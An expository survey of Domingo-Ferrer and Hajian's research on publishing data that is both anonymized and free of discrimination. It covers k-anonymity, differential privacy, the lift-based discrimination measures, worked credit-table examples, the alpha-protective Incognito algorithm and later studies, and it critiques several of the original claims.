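# Josep Domingo-Ferrer's joint work on privacy protection and discrimination prevention in published data

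## The two risks in publishing personal data and how the authors measured them

Banks, hospitals and statistical offices hold detailed records on individuals and often share them with researchers or other organizations. Some release a table with one row per person. Others use data mining to find patterns in the records and release only those, for instance that a bank usually refuses applicants who have paid late before. Either kind of release can hurt the people in the data. A reader may work out which record belongs to a neighbour and so learn the neighbour's salary or illness. The records may also reflect prejudice in past decisions, and a lender who derives rules from them will then keep treating women or an ethnic minority worse than others.

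Statisticians have worked on protecting privacy in published data since the 1970s. Data miners took up discrimination only in 2008, when Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini in Pisa published a method for finding it in past decisions. Between 2012 and 2015, Josep Domingo-Ferrer, Sara Hajian and several co-authors tried to solve the two problems together.

### The people and the papers

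Domingo-Ferrer, who held the UNESCO Chair in Data Privacy at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, came to the subject after long work on anonymizing statistical data. He was one of the twelve lawyers and computer scientists who wrote the October 2011 vision statement *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011). They described two risks. Privacy is at risk when analysts extract a model from people's data, and discrimination can follow when an organization uses the model to make decisions about people. They wrote that guaranteeing privacy while producing discriminatory profiles was "just a polite manner to do something very nasty". They also thought that protecting privacy and preventing discrimination support each other, because investigating discrimination requires very sensitive data, which privacy methods can make available.

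The statement offered a research programme but no method. In the same week, at a Eurostat and United Nations meeting in Tarragona, Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer presented a paper on protecting released data sets against both risks. Two workshop papers followed in December 2012. *A Study on the Impact of Data Anonymization on Anti-discrimination* (Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer, 2012) examined how anonymization affects the bias already in a table, which it can worsen. *Injecting Discrimination and Privacy Awareness Into Pattern Discovery* (Hajian, Monreale and colleagues, 2012) dealt with published patterns. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer, both from Tarragona, wrote it with Anna Monreale, Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti, all from Pisa.

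Most of the definitions and examples below come from Hajian's doctoral thesis, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), which grew out of this work. Domingo-Ferrer and Pedreschi supervised the thesis, and Hajian defended it on 10 June 2013. Two of its chapters became papers in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*. *Generalization-based privacy preservation and discrimination prevention in data publishing and mining* (Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and Farràs, 2014) covers tables. *Discrimination- and privacy-aware patterns* (Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) covers patterns and first appeared online in 2014.

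### A bank that shares its lending rules

Hajian uses the example of a bank to argue for treating the two risks together. The bank has mined rules for granting or refusing credit from a year of decisions in one city, and it wants to give these rules to its employees.

Suppose the bank considers only privacy and publishes a rule only if at least k applications support it, where k is, say, eight. This keeps out rules that describe one or two recognizable customers, but it allows "if the applicant is female, refuse credit" as long as the bank has turned down at least eight women. Because women are such a large group, a rule about them will pass the test more easily than most.

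Now suppose that the bank worries only about discrimination and fixes every rule that puts women at a disadvantage. It may still publish two rules that seem harmless: veterinarians get credit, and veterinarians who earn more than €15,000 a year get credit. If the first rule is based on 41 people and the second on 40, a reader can subtract and learn that exactly one veterinarian in the city got credit on an income of €15,000 or less. Anyone who knows the local veterinarians may be able to guess who that is, and so learn something about that person's income. Both rules clear a threshold of eight people, so a bank that checks its rules one at a time will not notice the leak.

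The numbers in the example are invented, and its second half depends on the bank publishing exact counts along with its rules. Publishing only the rules would not expose the veterinarian in this way, but the papers study patterns published with their counts, where the danger is real. The bank also can't safely apply known remedies for the two risks one after the other, because the second remedy may undo the first. The group therefore built combined methods, one for tables and one for patterns.

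### Measuring privacy

Deleting names from a table does little to protect the people in it. Hajian cites an estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that five-digit postcode, sex and date of birth together single out 87% of the population of the United States. Anyone with a voter list that contains these three attributes can match it against the table without names. A set of attributes that allows such matching is called a quasi-identifier.

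Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in the late 1990s as a defence against re-identification. A table is k-anonymous if at least k records share each combination of quasi-identifier values that occurs in it. An attacker who knows a victim's postcode, sex and birth date then has at most a one in k chance of picking the right record. Publishers usually achieve this by generalization, replacing exact values with broader ones, such as an age with an age range.

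The attacker may not need the right record, though. If all eight people who share a combination have the same disease, the attacker learns the victim's disease anyway. Two stricter properties address this:

- l-diversity requires every such group of records to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive attribute, here the disease.
- t-closeness requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in every group to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table.

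Differential privacy works differently, because it is a property of the procedure that produces the output and not of the published table. Take two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With ε = 0.1, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11; with ε = 1, the maximum is about 2.72. The formula limits what an adversary can learn about a person from the inclusion of that person's record in the data. An adversary may still learn from the output that veterinarians in general earn little, and draw conclusions about any veterinarian. Hajian's description of the formula as a guarantee that an adversary learns nothing about an individual is therefore too strong.

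### Measuring discrimination

The discrimination measures go back to the Pisa group, and they apply to rules. The support of a combination of values is the number of records that contain it. The confidence of a rule is the share of the records matching its conditions that also show its outcome. The rules of interest have the form

$$A, B \rightarrow C,$$

where A is a protected group, B is a context and C is a refusal. "Female, veterinarian → credit refused" is such a rule, and its confidence is simply the denial rate among female veterinarians. A protected attribute is one, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination; the papers call it potentially discriminatory.

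In these papers, discrimination is direct when decisions are based on a protected attribute and indirect when they are based on other attributes that correlate with it. A lender who refuses everyone in one postcode may in effect be refusing an ethnic minority, even if the data contain no column for ethnicity. The measures below apply only to rules that name the protected group, so they capture direct discrimination.

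Hajian gives figures for the veterinarians in a separate example. The bank refused 20 of the 34 women who applied (58.8%) and 19 of the 47 men (40.4%). The denial rate for all 81 applicants was 48.1%. The table lists every measure for this case.

| Measure | What it compares | Value here | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|---|
| slift (selection lift) | women's denial rate divided by men's | 1.45 | above 1 |
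| elift (extended lift) | women's denial rate divided by everyone's | 1.22 | above 1 |
| clift (contrasted lift) | women's denial rate divided by that of the most favoured group | 1.45 | above 1 |
| olift (odds lift) | women's odds of denial divided by men's | 2.11 | above 1 |
| slift_d | women's denial rate minus men's | 0.18 | above 0 |
| elift_d | women's denial rate minus everyone's | 0.11 | above 0 |
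| slift_c | women's approval rate divided by men's | 0.69 | below 1 |
| elift_c | women's approval rate divided by everyone's | 0.79 | below 1 |

The two measures ending in d are difference measures, and the two ending in c are chance measures. Clift equals slift here only because sex has two values in the data. With an attribute such as race, slift compares black applicants with all others, while clift compares them with the single group that has the lowest denial rate above zero. Requiring a rate above zero avoids division by zero, but it has the odd effect of excluding any group that the bank never refuses, even though the bank favours such a group most.

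Almost any data will show some inequality, so the authors set a threshold, alpha. A rule about a protected group is alpha-discriminatory if the chosen measure reaches alpha. A rule is frequent if its support and confidence exceed chosen minimums, and a table or set of patterns has alpha-protection if it yields no frequent alpha-discriminatory rules. Hajian uses the same definition of an alpha-discriminatory rule for all the measures, but it makes sense as written only for those that rise with discrimination. Low values of the chance measures indicate discrimination, so for these the definition should require a value at or below alpha.

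At alpha = 1.25 the veterinarian rule fails on slift but passes on elift because the two measures use different comparison groups. Slift compares women's denial rate with men's, while elift compares it with the rate for all applicants. Women are 42% of those applicants, so their own high denial rate raises the overall rate. This effect grows with the size of the protected group. If women made up more than four fifths of the applicants, elift could not reach 1.25 even if the bank refused every woman and no man. Slift is therefore more informative for a publisher who wants to know whether women fare worse than men.

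Hajian leaves the choice of measure open because legal systems differ. She writes that UK law mostly refers to the difference slift_d, the European Court of Justice puts more weight on slift, and US courts mainly use slift_c, the ratio of approval rates. Citing work by the Pisa group, she adds that the choice strongly affects which rules rank as the worst, and that the results differ most between slift and slift_c.

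### The four-fifths rule

That disagreement matters for the one place where the authors tie alpha to a legal standard. In a footnote to the 2014 paper, which also appears in the thesis, Hajian and colleagues quote an American rule of thumb. Under this rule, selecting any race, sex or ethnic group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. They equate the rule with clift at alpha = 1.25.

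The number is the inverse of four fifths, and the translation would be right if clift compared approval rates. But it compares denial rates, and the two tests can give opposite answers:

| Approval rates | Ratio of approval rates | Four-fifths rule | Ratio of denial rates | clift at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 0.95 | passes | 2.00 | fails |
| 40% and 30% | 0.75 | fails | 1.17 | passes |

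For two groups, the tests have the same threshold only when the favoured group's approval rate is five ninths, about 56%. Clift is stricter than the other test above that rate and more lenient below it. If the favoured group's approval rate is under 20%, clift cannot reach 1.25 even when everyone in the other group is turned down. Such low approval rates are common in hiring, which the rule was written for. The tests agree in the veterinarian example because the men's approval rate of 60% is close to 56%.

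The thesis already contains a better translation of the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's approval rate should be at least 0.8 times that of the most successful group. When there are only two groups, slift_c is the ratio of those rates. The slip does not damage the authors' methods, since alpha is a free parameter, but a publisher who achieves alpha-protection with clift at 1.25 cannot claim to have met the American standard.

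The footnote also wrongly cites the Equal Pay Act of 1963 as the source of the sentence, which comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against discrimination at work, adopted the guidelines with other federal bodies. The guidelines cover hiring, promotion and similar decisions, but not bank lending.

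The EEOC (1978) also allows exceptions to the four-fifths rule. A smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The veterinarians' approval ratio of 0.69 is well under four fifths, but with only 81 applicants, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten on a standard two-sided test, so an enforcement agency could reasonably decide not to pursue it. Alpha-protection has no significance test. The minimum support excludes the rarest combinations, but a rule that meets it counts in full, however weak the statistical evidence.

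By late 2026, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the 1978 guidelines. If the proposal goes through, an alpha of 1.25 will lose most of what legal backing it had, and publishers will have to justify their choice of alpha another way.

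## Why anonymizing data can increase or reduce discrimination

After a publisher chooses a discrimination measure and a threshold, anonymizing the table can move it above or below that threshold. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer worked out how this happens in their December 2012 study. They asked whether protecting privacy might remove discrimination as a side effect and, if not, whether publishers could adapt the same techniques to remove it deliberately. They considered generalization and suppression (deleting values or whole records). They excluded methods that put false values into the data because Sweden and other Nordic countries forbid or discourage them.

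### Seven applicants for credit

Their main example is a table of seven people who applied to a bank for credit:

| Job | Age | Sex | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | 31 | Female | Refused |
| Dancer | 32 | Female | Approved |
| Writer | 30 | Female | Refused |
| Writer | 30 | Male | Approved |
| Engineer | 35 | Male | Approved |
| Engineer | 38 | Male | Approved |
| Lawyer | 38 | Male | Refused |

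The bank refused two of the three women and one of the four men. Slift, the women's denial rate divided by the men's, is (2/3)/(1/4) = 2.67. Elift, which divides the women's rate by the denial rate of all seven applicants, is (2/3)/(3/7) = 1.56. Both are above the threshold of 1.2 used here. The table is not anonymous either, since every combination of sex, job and age occurs only once.

Suppose the publisher begins to anonymize the data by replacing the sex in one woman's record with "any-sex". She then counts as neither a man nor a woman, but still counts among all applicants. If the bank refused her, it has refused one of the two remaining women, and slift falls to 2. If the bank approved her, it has refused both remaining women, and slift rises to 4. Deleting the record has the same effect on slift, but a different effect on elift because it also changes the refusal rate for all applicants.

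| Record changed | slift, any-sex | elift, any-sex | slift, deleted | elift, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | 1.56 | 2.67 | 1.56 |
| An approved man | 2.00 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| The refused man | undefined | 1.56 | undefined | 2.00 |
| A refused woman | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| The approved woman | 4.00 | 2.33 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer write that removing a refused man can increase slift. This table has only one refused man, so removing him reduces the men's denial rate to zero and leaves the ratio undefined. The figures for any-sex also depend on leaving the blurred record out of both groups. Taken literally, the formula for slift compares women with everyone not labelled female, including the blurred record. Slift would then be 1.25 after blurring a refused woman and 5 after blurring the approved one. It would still change in the same direction in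 each case, but by a considerably different amount.

The authors wrongly conclude that only deleting approved men can bring both slift and elift under the threshold. If the publisher deletes both refused women, the one woman left has her credit, and both measures are zero. Even so, a good score may mean little, because the bank treated its applicants exactly as before and the publisher has only deleted the records of the women the bank turned down. A lender who learns rules from the cleaned table may well treat women better, but an investigator looking into the bank's decisions will find no sign in it that the bank refused any women.

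No single change in the example makes the table anonymous. When the publisher combines changes to reach 2-anonymity, the measured discrimination can depend on where the age bands divide. Suppose the publisher merges engineers and lawyers into "professional" and writers and dancers into "artist", sorts ages into two bands, and deletes any record that is still unique. If the bands divide at 35, only the male writer is unique. Deleting him leaves three men with identical values and three women with identical values, and slift falls to 2 and elift to 1.33. If the bands divide at 32, the approved dancer is unique too. Deleting both records leaves a table in which the bank refused both women and one of the three men, and slift rises to 3 and elift to 1.67. Both tables are 2-anonymous, so a publisher considering only privacy would have no reason to prefer either.

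### Merging values across a whole column

Publishers often coarsen a whole column at once. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer imagine a table with the same columns and many more records, and describe several possible outcomes of doing this.

Anonymizing data may leave discrimination unchanged. If a bank discriminates against dancers, merging the ages 30, 31 and 32 into one band doesn't change the rule about dancers. Anonymizing may also spread discrimination to other groups. When the publisher merges dancers and writers into "artist", the merged group can have a high denial rate because dancers did, and a lender who learns from the table will then refuse writers as well.

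Merging can even produce a discriminatory rule where there seemed to be none. Alpha-protection covers only frequent rules, those with enough records behind them. Suppose the minimum support is 20 refusals, and the bank has refused 9 of 12 men aged 30, 8 of 10 aged 31 and 7 of 9 aged 32, far more than at other ages. None of the three rules reaches 20, so the table passes. Once the publisher merges the ages, they form a single rule with 24 refusals out of 31, and the table fails. (The scenario is the authors', but the numbers are illustrative.) The bank was already refusing men of this age at a high rate, but each rule had too few refusals to count. Merging helps an investigator see this pattern, but it does harm if someone uses data mining to turn the table into lending rules.

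Coarsening can remove discrimination as the authors define it. If the publisher replaces every entry in the sex column with "any-sex", no rule can refer to women, and the table is alpha-protective with respect to sex. But other columns may still reveal an applicant's sex. Both dancers among the seven applicants are women, so a lender who refuses dancers would still be refusing women.

Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer conclude that anonymization has no fixed effect on discrimination, and a few counterexamples are enough to prove that. They also claim that coarsening whole columns reduces discrimination more than the other techniques do. The study doesn't support this ranking, because they built the scenarios by hand and measured no real data. For the same reason, publishers can't learn from it whether the harmful cases are common or rare.

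### Experiments on anonymized data

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) came much closer to an answer in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*. They anonymized three data sets that fairness researchers often use: Adult and ACSIncome, which contain American census data on income, and COMPAS, which contains risk scores for criminal defendants. They trained models on the original and anonymized versions and compared the predictions for men and women and for different races. They tested k-anonymity with k up to 100, l-diversity and t-closeness, and repeated every experiment 40 times.

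Anonymization mostly made treatment less equal. On the Adult data with k = 100, the gap between the shares of men and women for whom the model predicted a high income grew from 0.38 to almost 0.68. If a high predicted income means approval, this gap is the women's denial rate minus the men's, which is the measure slift_d applied to a model's decisions. Among people who really do have a high income, the gap between the sexes in how often the model recognized it grew from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. The paper's abstract reports damage of up to four orders of magnitude, but the results show a fourfold increase. For race in the same data, the increases were slight and appeared only at some values of k. On the other two data sets, at least two of the three group measures got worse for every protected attribute the researchers examined.

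Most of these results held when the researchers changed the set-up. Random forests and neural networks gave much the same results as the default model, as did samples as small as a tenth of the data. The effect of deleting records was less predictable. With k fixed at 10, the researchers raised the share of records that the anonymizer could delete from 10% to 50%. The gaps sometimes narrowed slightly, but on ACSIncome they stayed the same or widened. This fits the seven-record table, where the result depends on whose record is deleted.

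Arcolezi and colleagues also report that models trained on anonymized data treat similar people more alike. They warn against reading much into this, because anonymization itself makes people look similar. Another reason for caution is that the formula they print for one measure of this effect counts how often neighbours get the same prediction, yet they treat a lower value as better.

Harm looks like the usual result, at least under their conditions, which were severe. They treated every column except the outcome as a quasi-identifier, which forces far more coarsening than most publishers would need. The largest gaps come from k = 100, although they recommend moderate settings such as k = 10. Two of the three data sets concern income in the United States, so the study covers a narrower range of cases than the number of data sets suggests. A publisher with few quasi-identifiers and a small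 k may see much less harm.

### Differential privacy and two kinds of unfairness

Most research on privacy and fairness since 2019 has dealt with differential privacy, which protects people by adding random noise. Much of it measures accuracy, and it is easy to misread such results as being about discrimination in Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer's sense. Take 100 men and 100 women, half of each creditworthy, and two lending models:

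| | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Denial rate, men | Denial rate, women | slift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |

Model A approves 50 men and 50 women but often approves the wrong women. Model B makes ten mistakes in each group, but all its mistakes with men are undeserved approvals and all its mistakes with women are undeserved refusals. Slift detects only the problem with Model B, while comparing accuracy detects only the problem with Model A.

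In the best-known early finding, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that training an image or text model with differential privacy reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others. The usual training method limits how much any one record can change the model and then adds noise, so patterns that occur in few records are lost first. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise describes the loss as typically minor overall but possibly much greater for under-represented groups. A lender's model could lose accuracy in this way and still refuse men and women at the same rate, as Model A does.

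Cummings and co-authors proved a stricter result the same year. No classifier can satisfy pure differential privacy, guarantee exactly equal approval rates among qualified people of both groups, and still outperform a model that gives everyone the same answer. Under pure differential privacy, changing one person's record may make an output less likely, but never impossible. Changing records one at a time can turn any data set into any other, so a model that might result from one data set might result from all of them. It would have to be exactly fair for every conceivable population, and only a model that treats everybody identically is. The proof requires exact fairness, and the same authors showed that a classifier can be private, approximately fair and useful.

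*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) is more reassuring, and it covers both kinds of unfairness. It uses one general formula for differences in accuracy, in approval rates and in approval rates among qualified people, comparing each group with the whole population. (For approval rates, this is the comparison behind elift_d.) The bound on how much privacy changes fairness tightens as the training data grow. With enough data, a private model is therefore about as fair as the same model trained without noise, so if a lender's original model refused too many women, the private one will too.

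Noise can also affect decisions that involve no machine learning. In 2020, Pujol and co-authors simulated how differentially private census counts would change the allocation of American education funds and voting-rights benefits. With strict privacy settings, some groups lost more than others. For example, a community just above the cut-off for help with voting in its own language can lose that help if the noise lowers its count. This harm is closer to an unequal denial rate, but the group harmed may be a small district rather than one that discrimination law protects.

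Arcolezi and colleagues cite a few studies in which local differential privacy, where people add noise to their own data before handing them over, narrowed the gaps between groups. The noise did this by weakening the link between the protected attribute and the outcome. *Taming the Triangle* (2025), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy in machine learning, finds conflicts among the three but concludes that careful design can handle them in practice. The 2012 study's main conclusion therefore seems to hold for noise as well as for generalization.

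### Using privacy attacks to find discrimination

If anonymization can hide discrimination, the methods attackers use to undo anonymization might reveal that discrimination. Hajian pursued this idea with Salvatore Ruggieri, Faisal Kamiran and Xiangliang Zhang in *Anti-discrimination Analysis Using Privacy Attack Strategies* (2014). They saw that an authority looking for discrimination in incomplete or altered data is in much the same position as an attacker looking for confidential information in a published table.

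One of their methods deals with data that lack the protected attribute. It uses Fréchet bounds, which limit how far two groups of known size can overlap. If a people belong to one group and b to another, out of n in total, the number x who belong to both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ a+b-n) \le x \le \min(a,\ b).$$

Suppose a bank's records show that it refused 70 of 100 applicants from one postcode, but don't include ethnicity. If the authority learns from another source that 80 of the 100 belong to a minority, the bank must have refused at least 80 + 70 − 100 = 50 of those 80, or 62.5%. If the bank refuses 40% of applicants across the city, the authority has good reason to investigate. This doesn't prove discrimination, because the bank may also have refused all 20 of the other applicants in that postcode.

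Another method infers missing attributes from anonymized data. A third is for data that the owner has altered to conceal discrimination. It relies on owners usually changing as little as they can, which narrows down what the original data may have looked like. All three methods work equally well for a snooper, so a publisher who blocks them to protect privacy also blocks the authority.

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) later argued, in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, that property inference attacks reveal little about any individual and are more useful for auditing bias in training data. These attacks try to discover a general fact about a model's training data. The attacker trains many similar models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, and then trains another model to tell the two kinds apart. One published attack tests whether an image generator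 learned mainly from pictures of white men. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that the privacy risk is greater when the data come from one or a few people, such as health measurements on a single phone.

### Domingo-Ferrer's later views

*Josep Domingo Ferrer*, a profile published by the Catalan research institution ICREA, describes Domingo-Ferrer's work as an effort to reconcile efficiency, security, privacy, transparency, explainability and other ethical values. His recent papers on machine learning suggest that protecting privacy can require smaller sacrifices than people think.

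He mainly questions the membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a certain record was in a model's training data. In his example, Alice wants to know this about her neighbour Neil. Even if the attack succeeds, the record she finds may belong to someone else of the same age, sex and postcode. She can be sure it is Neil's only if the training data cover the entire population, in which case she already knew he was included. To learn Neil's income, she also needs everyone who matches his description to earn about the same. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that differential privacy, which can cut accuracy by ten percentage points or more at meaningful settings, may often be unnecessary, so trustworthy machine learning may be easier to achieve than people assume, "at least with respect to privacy".

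Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, turn this into a test. Besides conditions on the data, they require an attack to work against an accurate model that has not simply memorized its training data, to be affordable, and to be right at least 95% of the time when it reports a member. They calculate this last figure, the precision, as

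$$\text{Prec} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where p is the share of members among the people the attacker might test, TPR is the share of members the attack detects and FPR is the share of non-members it wrongly reports. Take an attack that detects 10% of members and wrongly reports 0.1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, its precision is 99%. If only a tenth are, which is the share the authors assume, it drops to 92% and the attack fails the test. Jebreel and colleagues find that the prominent attacks they reviewed do not meet all their conditions on realistic data and models.

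If they are right, some of the conflict over differential privacy goes away, because a developer who adds no noise need not worry about whose accuracy it will reduce. Domingo-Ferrer does not draw this conclusion in the 2025 paper, where he weighs privacy against accuracy, not fairness. It would not help with published tables either. He stresses that releasing a model is far safer than releasing the data, and the 2012 study was about releasing data.

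Plausible deniability may not be enough protection, because an insurer who is 80% sure that somebody was in a study of cancer patients may act on it. The risk also varies from person to person. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that some records remain vulnerable even in models that generalize well, and Domingo-Ferrer notes that unusual records are more sensitive. Members of small minorities are more likely to have unusual records, so a developer who drops strong protection because the average risk is low may expose some of the people whom discrimination law is meant to protect.

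Domingo-Ferrer has addressed fairness more directly in joint work on federated learning, in which many people's devices train a shared model and send in updates instead of their data. A saboteur can send false updates to spoil the model, and the usual defence is to reject updates that look odd. But people from a minority may send odd-looking updates because their data are different. Rejecting these updates is unfair and makes the model worse, because it never learns from those people. He and his co-authors designed a way to distinguish minority updates from false ones, and on three data sets it produced more accurate models than competing defences.

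## Publishing a table that is both anonymous and non-discriminatory

Anonymizing a table can raise or lower the discrimination in it, so a publisher can search the possible anonymized versions for one that also passes a discrimination test. Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and Farràs published an algorithm for this search in 2014.

Earlier methods removed discrimination by altering data, for instance by changing some refusals into approvals. Hajian and her co-authors avoid this because of the Nordic objections to false values. They use only full-domain generalization, so if one age becomes a range, every age does. Coarsening only some entries would lose less information, but it would leave analysts with columns that mix exact and broad values.

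### Ten applicants for credit

Hajian explains the method with this table:

| ID | Sex | Race | Weekly hours | Salary | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | White | 40 | High | Approved |
| 2 | Male | Asian-Pacific | 50 | Medium | Approved |
| 3 | Male | Black | 35 | Medium | Refused |
| 4 | Female | Black | 35 | Medium | Refused |
| 5 | Male | White | 37 | Medium | Approved |
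| 6 | Female | American Indian | 37 | Medium | Approved |
| 7 | Female | White | 35 | Medium | Refused |
| 8 | Male | Black | 35 | High | Approved |
| 9 | Female | White | 35 | Low | Refused |
| 10 | Male | White | 50 | High | Approved |

Anyone who knows that an applicant is white and works 40 hours can pick out record 1 and learn that he has a high salary. The bank also refused three of the four women but only one of the six men. A rule counts as frequent here if at least 30% of the records support it, and "female → refused" just meets that minimum.

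Suppose the quasi-identifier consists of race and sex. The publisher can show or hide sex, and can show exact race, show only white or non-white, or hide race entirely. The six possible versions of the table form a generalization lattice, a diagram in which each step upwards coarsens one column by one level. The exact data are at the bottom, and the version that hides both columns is at the top.

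| Sex | Race | Smallest group | 3-anonymous | elift for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Exact | 1 | No | 1.88 |
| Shown | Two groups | 2 | No | 1.88 |
| Shown | Hidden | 4 | Yes | 1.88 |
| Hidden | Exact | 1 | No | No rule about women |
| Hidden | Two groups | 5 | Yes | No rule about women |
| Hidden | Hidden | 10 | Yes | No rule about women |

With k = 3, three versions are anonymous. If sex is the protected attribute and alpha is 1.2, only the two that hide sex are also alpha-protective. For any table of at least k records, the version at the top of the lattice satisfies both requirements, so the method always finds an answer, though that answer may be useless.

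### How the algorithm searches

A lattice grows quickly with the number of columns. The census data that Domingo-Ferrer and his colleagues used in their experiments have eight columns with two to five levels each, which gives 27,000 versions. They therefore adapted Incognito, an algorithm that Kristen LeFevre, David DeWitt and Raghu Ramakrishnan published in 2005, which finds every k-anonymous full-domain generalization without testing every version.

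Incognito relies on three properties of k-anonymity. Under the subset property, a table that is k-anonymous on several columns is also k-anonymous on any subset of them. If the table is not k-anonymous on exact race alone, the algorithm can discard every version that shows exact race. Under the generalization property, a k-anonymous table stays k-anonymous when the publisher coarsens it. Under the roll-up property, the counts for a coarser version are sums of the counts for a finer one, so the algorithm rarely has to go back to the original records.

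Alpha-protection also has the subset and roll-up properties, and a weaker form of the generalization property. This lets the new algorithm, alpha-protective Incognito, run both tests in one search:

1. It takes one column of the quasi-identifier at a time, starting with the exact values, and counts the records with each value.
2. If any value occurs in fewer than k records, it discards that level of detail and tries the next coarser one.
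3. If the level passes and the column still shows a protected attribute, the algorithm calculates the discrimination measure for each rule about a protected group. It discards the level if a frequent rule reaches alpha.
4. It combines the surviving levels into pairs of columns and repeats the tests on the pairs, then on sets of three, and so on until it has covered the whole quasi-identifier.

In the ten-record table, showing exact race fails the privacy test because two races each occur only once, and showing sex fails the discrimination test. That leaves two pairs to examine, and both pass. Plain Incognito discards only exact race at this stage, so it has four pairs to examine.

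To save time, the publisher can set a granularity level, tau, so that the algorithm tests for discrimination only in combinations of up to tau columns. With tau = 1, it would check how the bank treated women, but not how it treated women who work 35 hours.

### What happens when groups merge

The generalization property of alpha-protection follows from a fact about averages. If a publisher merges several groups, the denial rate of the merged group is a weighted average of their rates, so it can't exceed the rate of the worst-treated group. For groups with $y_i$ applicants and $x_i$ refusals,

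$$\min_i \frac{x_i}{y_i} \le \frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{y_1+\dots+y_n} \le \max_i \frac{x_i}{y_i}.$$

Elift divides a group's denial rate by the rate for everyone in the same context. Merging protected groups doesn't change that overall rate, so the merged group's elift is no higher than the highest elift among the original groups. Clift divides by the denial rate of the most favoured group, which is the lowest rate. Merging can't lower it, so clift can't increase either.

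The argument fails for slift, because merging groups changes who they are compared with. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of three ethnic groups and refuses 20, 50 and 50 of them. For each of the two groups with 50 refusals, slift is 50% divided by 35%, or 1.43. If the publisher merges these two groups, they are compared only with the group that had 20 refusals, so slift rises to 2.5, while elift stays at 1.25.

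Even for clift, the proof depends on an unstated assumption that the bank refused someone in every group. Suppose there are three groups of 100 people, and the bank refused nobody in the first and 50 people in each of the other two. Clift excludes groups without refusals, so the other two both score 1. If the publisher merges the first group with one of them, the merged group's denial rate is 25%, and the remaining group's score rises to 2.

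Two further limits apply to both elift and clift. The property covers only the coarsening of protected attributes. Merging two ranges of working hours, for example, can create a gap between the sexes that neither range had, because more of the women may work the hours at which the bank refuses most people. The property also requires that no rule reaches alpha, however few records support it, since several rare rules can merge into a frequent one. When only rare rules reach alpha, the algorithm should therefore keep the version but still test the coarser ones above it. Hajian's printed pseudocode, however, queues coarser versions only after a failure, so a program that followed it literally could accept some of them untested.

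The averaging that makes the search efficient can also hide a badly treated group. The bank refused two of the three black applicants. Once the publisher merges them with the other non-white applicants, the refusal rate falls to two in five, the same as for white applicants.

### What hiding sex does not prevent

The version that hides sex and shows race in two groups still gives exact hours. A lender who mines the table will quickly notice that the bank refused four of the five people who work 35 hours and nobody else. If the lender adopts the rule "35 hours → refuse", it will turn down three of the four women and two of the six men. The women's denial rate is then 2.25 times the men's, and elift for the lender's decisions is 1.5, above the threshold of 1.2 that the table met.

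These are the same three women the bank refused. Slift was 4.5 in the original data. It has halved only because the rule also rejects applicant 8, a man with a high salary.

The privacy problem also remains, because the worked example leaves hours out of the quasi-identifier. Anyone who knows a white applicant who works 40 hours can still find record 1. Adding hours would fix this. One 3-anonymous version of the table then hides race and sex and groups hours into under 40 and 40 or more. The bank refused four of the seven applicants who work under 40 hours and none of the others. A lender who refuses everyone working under 40 hours will reject all four women, including the one the bank approved, and half the men.

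Hajian warns elsewhere in the thesis that removing a protected attribute from training data "does not work", because a model can use correlated attributes instead. This warning applies to her own example, since replacing every entry in a column with "any-sex" effectively removes the attribute.

Hajian proposes an extension for such cases. The publisher lists the attributes that correlate strongly with protected ones, and the algorithm tests rules about them as if they were protected. This would catch the problem here, because the denial rate for people working 35 hours is 80%, twice the overall rate, and even the band under 40 hours has an elift of 1.43. At alpha = 1.2 the publisher would have to hide hours completely. That would leave salary and two race groups with identical denial rates, so a lender could learn little about creditworthiness except from salary. The extension also depends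 on the publisher knowing which attributes to list, and she gives no experiments on it.

Lenders may have a legitimate reason to consider salary, even though the women in the table earn less. Hajian sketches another variant for differences that such a reason explains. It compares each refused applicant with others who are similar in the legally relevant respects, and counts a refusal as discriminatory only if similar people outside the protected group fared much better. She suggests coarsening the relevant attributes until no such cases remain. But coarsening also makes people with different salaries look similar, which weakens the comparison.

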